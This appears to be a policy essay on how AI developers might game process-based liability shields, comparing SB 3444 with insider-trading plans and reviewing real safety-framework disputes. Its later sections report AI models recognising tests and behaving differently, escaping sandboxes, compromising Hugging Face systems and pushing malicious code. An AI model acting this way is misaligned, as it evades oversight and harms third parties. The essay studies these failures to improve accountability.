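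Good test results from one model also cannot guarantee that an updated version is safe, even when the update is tiny. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows that researchers can deliberately build a model that behaves well in tests but becomes misaligned after one harmless-looking training update. The paper doesn't claim that this happens in ordinary training.

Pellworth could also avoid a difficult test by describing P5's intended use very narrowly. It could say that P5 is for office work and programming, ban biological research in its terms of service, and test only for problems in offices. Limits like these can be legitimate. Buhl and colleagues treat them as a normal part of a safety case, and give medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a developer might exclude. But they add that the developer may need to explain how it will prevent the excluded use. A ban in the terms of service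 would not stop someone who wants to use P5 to make a weapon.

Here the wording of SB 3444 is stronger. The protocol must describe tests for "reasonably foreseeable" critical harms, and the bill names biological weapons, so Pellworth would probably break the rule by ignoring them. Narrowing the scope would work better for less obvious dangers, such as an office assistant that disables hospital equipment while trying to fix a network. If Pellworth persuaded a court that this harm was unforeseeable, it would be protected despite never having tested for it, because the shield isn't limited to the uses described in the protocol. The closest parallel is an executive who leaves a trading plan alone but times company news around it, since both follow the rule for the part it covers and take advantage of what it leaves out.

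### Keeping outsiders at a distance

Pellworth has a good reason to keep its fifty questions secret, because they might help someone make a weapon and developers could train future models on the answers. But it could also black out the number of questions, the scoring method and the results for earlier versions, which a critic would need to spot selective testing. Investors had a similar problem with unpublished trading plans.

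The bill's redaction rule forbids hiding results just because they are embarrassing, but an outsider can't easily show that a redaction is improper without seeing the hidden text. An injured person might obtain the full document in a lawsuit, though not if the judge accepted the shield and dismissed the case before the two sides exchanged evidence. Also, if Pellworth never ran a test, it has no results to redact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that developers' reports may emphasize the defenses they tested and omit attacks they did not try.

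SB 3444 lets Pellworth do without outside reviewers as long as its protocol states that it uses none. Under a law that required an independent verifier, as the first version of California's SB 813 did, Pellworth would look for a lenient one. Suppose that three verifiers would approve a weak application 20%, 40% and 70% of the time. Pellworth's chance of approval would be 43% if the state assigned a verifier at random, 70% if Pellworth could choose the most lenient, and 86% if it could apply to each in turn until one approved, assuming they decided independently.

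None of this would technically violate a law that let developers choose their verifiers and keep rejections private. The factories in Gujarat that hired their own pollution auditors are a closer parallel than trading plans, because Rule 10b5-1 never required outside approval of those plans.

### Choosing not to know

Pellworth's last option is to skip the test that worries it most. Suppose a proper trial, in which volunteers try to plan a biological attack with P5's help, would cost $2 million. Pellworth thinks there is a 10% chance that the trial would reveal a serious danger, which would cost $50 million to fix. Running the trial and acting on the result would therefore cost $7 million on average.

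Running the trial would not reduce Pellworth's liability. If Pellworth skips the trial and P5 contributes to a disaster, it may have been careless, but SB 3444 excuses carelessness. If it runs the trial and gets a bad result, it must either pay for a fix or release P5 despite the known danger, which could count as reckless. A company that cared only about money would skip the trial. Under ordinary negligence law, by contrast, a victim could argue that any reasonable developer would have run it.

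The bill does not require any particular test, so skipping this one doesn't violate its text. But Pellworth's staff have already warned of the danger, so if managers canceled the trial because they feared the result, a court might decide they knew enough to be reckless. The strategy works better at a company where nobody puts such worries in writing, so the shield could also discourage employees from reporting problems.

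Pellworth's ignorance does not make P5 any less dangerous. An executive who avoids reading the draft results before signing a trading plan, by contrast, is doing what the SEC wants, because someone who doesn't know the results can't trade on them.

### Why a safety case would be hard to judge

A lawmaker might try to stop Pellworth by requiring a safety case and a competent reviewer. Pellworth would find it much harder to meet that requirement with a trivial protocol. But the reviewer would have to decide whether Pellworth's argument was good enough, and experts do not agree on how to do that. Buhl and colleagues expect disagreement about what makes a safety case adequate, and acknowledge that weak ones might sometimes pass because review is subjective. They consider it unclear whether safety cases or fixed rules are easier to game. Feakins and colleagues add that it is not settled which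 dangers a developer must consider, or who should decide.

An outside review of one published safety case shows how much can depend on a single disputed step. The safety case argued that a model with harmful goals could not cause severe harm unless it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes this with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its newly installed, faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market within 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything for this to happen, so the example shows that a system can do great damage without being good at hiding, though it doesn't prove that the model was dangerous.

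The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support for the claim the safety case needed, that the model lacked the same abilities in real use. If Pellworth's reviewer confuses these two claims, they could approve a safety case on the basis of a sound test result that doesn't support it.

Reviewers depend on the developer for most of their information. In this case, they had no detailed description of the system, who would use it or how people would supervise it. Some of that information may not have existed, and some may have been confidential. The review covered only one type of risk but took six people about four months of combined working time, and Pellworth would probably want its answer sooner.

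Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that safety tests usually assume a model will behave the same in use as in testing. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly identify tests 80% of the time, but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. Evaluators may therefore be unable to tell from what a model writes whether it noticed the test.

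How much suspicion of a test changes safety results is less certain. *SayDo* (2026) gave hazardous tasks to models that could control robots. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. If it suspected every test and nothing in real use, and if suspicion caused the whole difference, testing would understate its unsafe behavior by 15 percentage points. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model recognized that the test might reward refusal and still carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also reviews mixed evidence. In some experiments, changing a model's awareness of a test altered its behavior, but in another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers.

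Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect as models get better at hiding their awareness of being tested. A developer could therefore run every test honestly, report every result and still qualify for the liability shield with a dangerous model. A dishonest developer could also make its tests easy to recognize. Trading plans under Rule 10b5-1 don't pose this problem because they can't detect when they are being checked.

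### Gaming, honest error and self-deception

Suppose Pellworth and two other companies publish the same safety document, with a threshold of 65% and a score of 62%. Pellworth chose the threshold to fit the score. The second company chose it in advance, on the advice of an expert who turned out to be wrong. Managers at the third saw the score first, felt sure their model was safe, and sincerely convinced themselves that 65% was the right threshold. If the models are equally dangerous, the public faces the same risk from all three, even though only Pellworth has gamed the rule.

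Self-deception may be getting easier. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now a team in a hurry can have an AI system draft much of one. The result may be coherent even if nobody at the company understands the argument well enough to notice a mistake. The managers who approve it might honestly believe they have checked everything.

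A court would need records that are not in the published document to tell these companies apart, such as dated drafts, discarded results and messages between staff. Those might show that someone at Pellworth knew the threshold was a pretense. Even then, the company that made an honest mistake would keep the shield, because the exception for recklessness would not cover it, and the company that deceived itself probably would too.

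A regulator that saw many safety documents could also check them for bias toward release. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a company too cautious, whereas gaming and self-deception will usually favor release. If thresholds nearly always ended up just above the scores, that would be good evidence of bias across the industry, though it would not show which companies were dishonest.

A single discrepancy is much weaker evidence. In the simulation by Burnat and Davidson, ordinary sampling error led the auditor to flag an honest company in about 5% of checks. Over four independent checks, an honest company would have nearly a one-in-five chance of being flagged at least once. A regulator that treated every discrepancy as gaming would therefore accuse many honest companies, but if it always accepted sampling error as an excuse, Pellworth could keep exaggerating.

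## Is there evidence that AI developers already behave this way?

Courts have tested almost none of the laws that shield AI developers from liability for following a procedure. The broad shields in Illinois and California never took effect, and the narrower Texas defense is less than a year old. The evidence therefore comes from voluntary safety frameworks and from disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, which punish a developer for breaking its published commitments but don't give it immunity for keeping them. Companies have less to gain from gaming these frameworks and laws than from gaming a shield.

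Developers have loosened their commitments, interpreted them narrowly and withheld evidence that was less reassuring than what they published. The public record rarely shows why, and most of these episodes have a plausible innocent explanation.

### Frameworks that became looser

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for, in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause makes OpenAI's commitment depend partly on its least careful competitor, although one company's caution does achieve less once an equally dangerous system is on the market.

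Anthropic's changes in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy were larger. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to go with the policy, with no binding commitments on its internal use of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. The two sides seem to disagree more about whether the changes were justified than about what changed.

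Under SB 53, a company with two documents can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary one and its modest promises in the one the state enforces. The enforced document would then resemble the easy protocol that the imaginary Pellworth wrote to qualify for SB 3444. But a cautious lawyer would advise even an honest company to split its promises this way, because the law punishes companies for breaking promises, not for making weak ones.

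Anthropic also updated its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons, according to the list of changes in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The same report assesses Anthropic's models for those dangers. A company that updates its thresholds while assessing its models could fit the thresholds to the results, as Pellworth did, but it could also be making a threshold stricter, so the timing alone proves little.

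### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of the model's safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its own safety report. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

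Nobody disputes the delay or the missing report, and neither broke a law at the time. Both companies' explanations may be sincere, but each company postponed or avoided a document by deciding how to label its own model. A developer could similarly use labels to claim SB 3444's exemption for models that have not materially changed.

### The SB 53 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute over a binding framework began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that rating to guard against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI apparently released the model without those safeguards, which would violate SB 53.

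OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called its wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only when a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, so it considered the safeguards unnecessary.

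Calvin did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. On OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards applied therefore depended on the model's long-range autonomy, which only OpenAI was judging.

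The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation appears to have followed. OpenAI did release the model without those safeguards, and it published its narrower reading at the same time. Whether this broke the law depends on what the framework meant.

The episode looks more like poor drafting than a plan to game the law. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company change its safety framework as needed. A company that wanted to skip the safeguards without legal risk could have amended its framework first, as Pellworth would have done. But if courts accept a company's later explanation of its ambiguous promises, other developers will have a reason to write ambiguous ones.

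### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative case is a review of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewer was METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The report is close to a safety case, and the review shows how much an expert can disagree with an argument while accepting its conclusion.

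Part of the 186-page report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as of July 15, as low. It had previously rated the risk very low and thought the evidence might still support that rating.

Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the expected harm from misalignment it already knew about was low. It also thought its models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behavior in all situations. Misalignment that appeared only in certain situations was harder to rule out, so Anthropic argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

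The claim about unnoticed misalignment rested on four others, about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic had trained the current models, and its tests of their behavior. Anthropic used "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" for the conclusion of each, but "very unlikely" for the overall conclusion. Several weak reasons can make a strong case if they are independent, but the case is much weaker if they could all be wrong for the same reason, for example because models from several generations behaved well when they recognized a test.

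In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but for a different main reason. They relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to have good goals.

A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its goals are, but this argument stops working as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. These numbers are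 invented, but they show why a reviewer could accept Anthropic's conclusion for July and still have little confidence that the same argument would work for a later model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious problem for a safety case, because a method that would produce the same result for a dangerous model provides little evidence that the current model is safe.

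The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was low, because that view depended mainly on the models' capabilities. But the examples weakened one of the arguments that a finding of low risk would depend on more heavily once models became more capable.

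Anthropic would apparently have qualified under a law that shielded any developer whose outside reviewer agreed that the risk was low. It probably would not have qualified if the statute had been changed, perhaps by only a few words, to require the reviewer to find that the developer's own argument supported that conclusion.

METR had criticized Anthropic's arguments before. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the section on automated AI research adequately supported its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions of both reports, so the reviews apparently had some effect.

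METR's October review has limits too. The reviewers described it as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the models or inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

### When the private version was less reassuring

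In November, METR published a second, much deeper review, which examined Anthropic's claims about how much AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic had told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

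METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

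Anthropic's public statement fairly described its central estimate but left out the uncertainty. As with the withheld monitoring examples, someone who read both versions would be more worried than someone who read only the public one. The two cases are consistent with each other, but they are too few to establish a habit.

Some of the secrecy has a respectable reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A company would want to hide evidence of rapid progress from competitors, so even honest redactions could make the public version look more reassuring than the full one.

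METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and that they mattered, which most readers of a company document would never find out. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers usually grant assessors access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. These ties are a better reason to doubt METR's reassuring conclusions than its critical ones, since friendship would not normally lead a reviewer to call a report far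 from adequate.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic's August report listed as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Since then, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) has reported that Anthropic's newest model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

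In a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The new model may simply behave better. But it would also score 3.1% if it recognized nine out of ten scenarios as tests and always behaved well in those, while misbehaving in 31% of the rest. In that case, its misbehavior rate when it doesn't suspect a test would have fallen only from 39% to 31%, assuming that Mythos 5 behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test.

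In a similar case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions against real people during a cybersecurity test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of the test.

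None of this is gaming by the company, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating a fact that weakens its own evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the related difficulty of telling whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on the published tests. Cotra therefore worries that people are planning to audit safety claims before companies make claims that anyone can clearly verify.

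### Published procedures in court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July attack by the company's AI agents. About 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about its safety practices.

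In an August report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by saying California was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions.

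OpenAI's statement cites its procedures as evidence of good conduct, mostly after the attack. It does not argue that following a procedure excuses the company from liability, and no California law would clearly support that argument. Even SB 3444 would not have protected the company, because the attack did not cause the deaths or the billion dollars of damage that its liability shield required.

So far, OpenAI's published documents have been more useful to the state than to OpenAI. Bonta cites the company's safety promises as evidence of deception and its research on how hard its models are to supervise as evidence of danger. Ramakrishnan warned that disclosure carries this risk. The case also shows that a safety document can restrain a company even if it offers no legal protection, since a developer that makes false promises may be liable for them.

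One allegation directly concerns selective disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. The incidents it did not make public may have been minor or repetitive, and SB 53 generally requires a report only when a loss of control leads to injury or damage. A court will have to decide whether omitting them made OpenAI's public statements misleading.

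The money at stake could be small for OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court treated 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $265,000. They would be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and an order changing how OpenAI works. The case is a few weeks old, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

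The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on December 4. By October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The companies' strongest defense may be that the AI Act does not apply. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

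The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real companies' computers. But the Act describes such testing as deliberate and outside a laboratory or simulation, so an agent's escape from a simulation may not count. The argument for exemption would be weaker if the model were already on sale. Unlike a process-based safe harbor, the exemption doesn't require a developer to follow any procedure, so a company that contained its agents carelessly could benefit as much as a careful one.

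### Companies that published bad news

Developers have also disclosed much that Pellworth would have kept quiet. In July, Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which that search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

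Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts to share with METR. That suggests outside review can improve a company's disclosures even before the reviewer reads anything.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with volunteering other alarming facts in August. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and had let unmonitored agents run unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Few outsiders could have discovered either mistake, so these admissions are better evidence of candor than reports of incidents that a victim or tester already knew about. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, but UK AISI had published its own account more than two months earlier.

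A company can disclose an incident and still describe it too favorably. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and later backed away from that claim. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better, according to Mowshowitz.

OpenAI's framework has constrained its development work in one case. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra, after tests showed that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A company interested only in paperwork could have raised the threshold or disputed the result. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181*, however, that Astra was still on track for a wide release. OpenAI also called for California to go beyond the reporting that SB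 53 requires, according to Fortune (2026), but it did so after the Hugging Face attack, when it had a damaged reputation to repair.

These companies clearly care about more than minimizing their liability. But they made most of these disclosures before California sued, when they had no liability shield to preserve by keeping quiet. Under a rule like SB 3444, they would have had the same reason as Pellworth not to look.

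## Which design features resisted gaming, and would they work for AI?

The SEC changed several parts of the trading-plan defense at once, so researchers can rarely tell which change had which effect. Honigsberg and Jackson consider the evidence strongest for the waiting period, because behavior changed most where the new rule applied most directly. There is much less evidence about most other features, and some would have to work differently for AI.

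### A delay before relying on the procedure

Quick sales almost disappeared when the 90-day wait began, but the wait's effect on insiders' profits is disputed. Divakaruni and colleagues found that executives' abnormal returns did not decline.

The SEC's final rule, *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), explains that outsiders could rarely tell what insiders knew when they signed a plan. A wait makes that knowledge less important because many secrets come out or go stale in the meantime. The SEC used its judgment to set the exact length. It acknowledged that academic studies gave no precise figure, although Jagolinzer had found that bad news tended to arrive about 72 days after insiders adopted plans.

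An AI developer's secret does not become outdated in this way. If Pellworth, the imaginary company, knows in June that its model P5 can help an amateur make a biological weapon, P5 will still be able to do so in September. For AI, a delay is useful because it can make the developer choose its tests and thresholds before seeing the results, and it gives outsiders time to check those choices. The AI counterpart is therefore a gap between filing the test criteria and releasing a model under them. No AI shield now in force works this way, so the idea is untested.

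In the stock market, honest insiders who need cash bear part of the burden, and their companies may too. The Mercatus Center cites research finding that companies with stricter trading policies pay their executives about 13% more in total. For a developer, the main drawback is a later release. The SEC refused to exempt insiders in financial hardship because examining each person's finances would make the defense less predictable. Developers would request similar exemptions from an AI law, for example to replace a model that has a security flaw.

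### One plan at a time, or tests registered in advance

Nobody has separately measured the effect of limiting insiders to one plan. The SEC wanted to stop insiders from adopting several plans and canceling the least profitable ones. It first proposed allowing one plan for each class of a company's securities. A commenter pointed out that the values of different classes tend to move together, so an insider could still adopt a plan for each class and cancel the least profitable ones. The SEC then extended the limit to cover all classes combined.

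A developer can do something similar with tests and model versions. Developers need to experiment, so limiting them to one test would be foolish. A better counterpart would require them to register the tests that count and report every attempt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering a study. Trying fifteen prompts may be fine, but readers need to know about it. A law could treat five slightly different versions of P5 as one model and require all five results.

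The developer should also register what its tests can detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends fixing the types of harm, the failure rate the tests should detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria in advance. This would show that Pellworth's fifty questions are too few to detect rare failures reliably. If P5 gives a dangerous answer once in 100 tries, fifty independent questions will miss the problem about 61% of the time. Pellworth would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

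*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes stricter statistical standards for studies of whether a model helps people do harm. Such a study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough. Suppose a 5-point increase in amateurs' scores would be dangerous, and Pellworth finds a 2-point increase with a margin of error of 6 points. The result is not statistically significant, but the true increase could be as large as 8 points, so Pellworth would need a more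 precise study to rule out a dangerous increase.

Registration has drawbacks. Publishing the details of a biological test could help someone make a weapon, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry and review the methods before data collection starts. Fixed tests can also miss unexpected problems, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that testers keep exploring without a script too. Both proposals are sensible, but there seems to be no evidence yet on how well they work against a developer that wants to cheat.

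### Changes that restart the clock

Under the old rule, a changed trading plan already counted as a new plan, but this barely restricted insiders because the new plan could start trading at once. Treating changes as new plans became a serious restriction only when the SEC added a delay before trading could start, and nobody has measured its effect separately from the delay's. It also doesn't stop insiders from cancelling a plan without replacing it.

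Minor changes to a trading plan, such as an adjustment for a stock split, do not restart the waiting period. Minor changes are harder to distinguish from material ones for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how people access it. The certificate would be downgraded or flagged for review after a material change, but there is no consensus yet on how large a change in abilities should count as material.

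A law could at least stop a developer from avoiding review by splitting a large change into small steps, if it required each model to be compared with the last one that an outsider tested. Suppose that model is P5, which answers 20% of the hardest biology questions, and each later model scores 4 points higher than the one before. If a rise of 10 points requires a new review, the third model after P5 triggers one, because it scores 32%, which is 12 points above P5.

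However, a developer might put off a useful security fix to avoid a new wait. A sensible rule would let stricter safeguards take effect immediately and delay only looser ones. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a change makes the safeguards stricter or looser.

### Prompt public disclosure

The evidence that disclosure resists gaming is mixed. Signs of backdating in gifts of shares disappeared once insiders had to report the gifts within two days. But canceled plans, which companies may disclose months later, still tend to come before price rises.

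The gift rule is more relevant to Pellworth's behavior than the waiting period is. Executives who backdated gifts chose a favorable date after looking at past share prices, just as Pellworth chose a favorable threshold of 65% after seeing P5's score of 62%. An official timestamp on the gift report or the threshold makes this much harder.

The design of the form also matters. After the reform, insiders gave the adoption date for only about 80% of planned sales, up from about 50%. Kim and colleagues suggest that insiders left the date out partly because Form 4 had no space for it. An AI law should prescribe a form with spaces for the filing date, the number of versions tested and the result for each.

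More disclosure does not always help, and it can make a delay harmful. Yang's *Disclosing and cooling-off* models insiders who announce their trades beforehand. The announcement protects small investors if the insider knows a lot that they don't. If the insider knows little, it mainly gets the insider a better price and can leave small investors worse off. A longer wait helps small investors when trades are unannounced, but hurts them when trades are announced, because it slows the flow of information into prices. US insiders usually disclose plans only in later company reports, so neither version fits the current rule exactly. These results depend on how share prices work and do not carry over to AI, but they are a reason to test combinations of conditions rather than just add more.

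Disclosure can reveal dangerous methods, help a developer's competitors and give injured people evidence for a lawsuit. A law could reduce the first two risks by requiring developers to send the full record to a verifier and a summary to the public. Developers would still fear lawsuits, so they would still have some reason not to look for problems.

### Personal certification and continuing good faith

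The certification that directors and officers must now sign is untested as a separate safeguard. The SEC wanted it to remind them of their existing duties, and said it would not create a new basis for liability. Many brokers already asked for similar statements, so the requirement may have changed little.

The evidence for requiring auditors to sign is somewhat better. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites research on financial audits showing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. For AI, both the lead verifier and the executive who approves a release could sign. The executive could certify that the verifier has received all the evidence against the safety claim, including failed tests and warnings from staff.

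Requiring a signature takes little effort, but it could encourage an executive to avoid hearing bad news. US insider trading law partly addresses this problem. Courts treat insiders as aware of information if they consciously avoided it or were reckless in not knowing it, so an executive who refuses to look at draft results may still have no defense. An AI law could use the same definition of awareness and require the executive to ask the responsible staff before signing.

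The duty to act in good faith throughout a plan is also untested, since few courts have ruled on plans under the new conditions. But it can cover tricks that lawmakers did not foresee. The SEC noted that a pattern of trading can be evidence of wrongdoing, such as when an insider cancels a plan and soon trades outside it. A court could draw a similar inference about a developer that loosens its protocol days before a release.

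A broad good-faith condition makes it harder for companies to know in advance whether they qualify, and that certainty is why they want a safe harbor. It would also lead to long arguments in court about motives.

### A verifier the developer neither picks nor pays

The strongest evidence for any of these features comes from outside the stock market, in the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits. Auditors became much more honest once factories neither chose nor paid them. However, the experiment tested several changes together, and pollution is easy to remeasure.

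*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an auditor's pay never depend on the findings. It says this isn't enough, because an auditor who wants more work from the same company still has a reason to please it. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. Even the Illinois audit requirement, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes as the first of its kind, lets developers choose and pay their auditors.

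Auditor independence will be hard to achieve in such a small industry. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's fees. To keep every client below 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients, even if they all pay equally, and there may not be enough leading AI developers for several firms to do that. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let others on the team do so if they disclose it.

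An independent verifier also needs access. The same paper recommends that auditors choose their own measures of safety, see confidential records, and assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. Developers would promise not to train models on the auditors' questions, and auditors could plant distinctive text in the questions to detect whether a developer breaks that promise.

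The paper defines four levels of assurance, and a verifier could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good verifier would have to trust some of what the developer says. Verification also takes up the verifier's time, delays releases and risks leaking confidential information.

### Losing protection when events contradict the safety claim

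A safe harbor for AI could remove a developer's protection when its model does something the developer said it could not do. Trading plans have no equivalent feature. An insider who signed a plan honestly keeps the defense, however suspicious the sale looks after a price crash. The text of SB 3444 on the Illinois General Assembly's website had no equivalent either. The feature is therefore untested, but it would make careless developers more likely to lose protection, and a shield must do that to preserve the incentive for safety.

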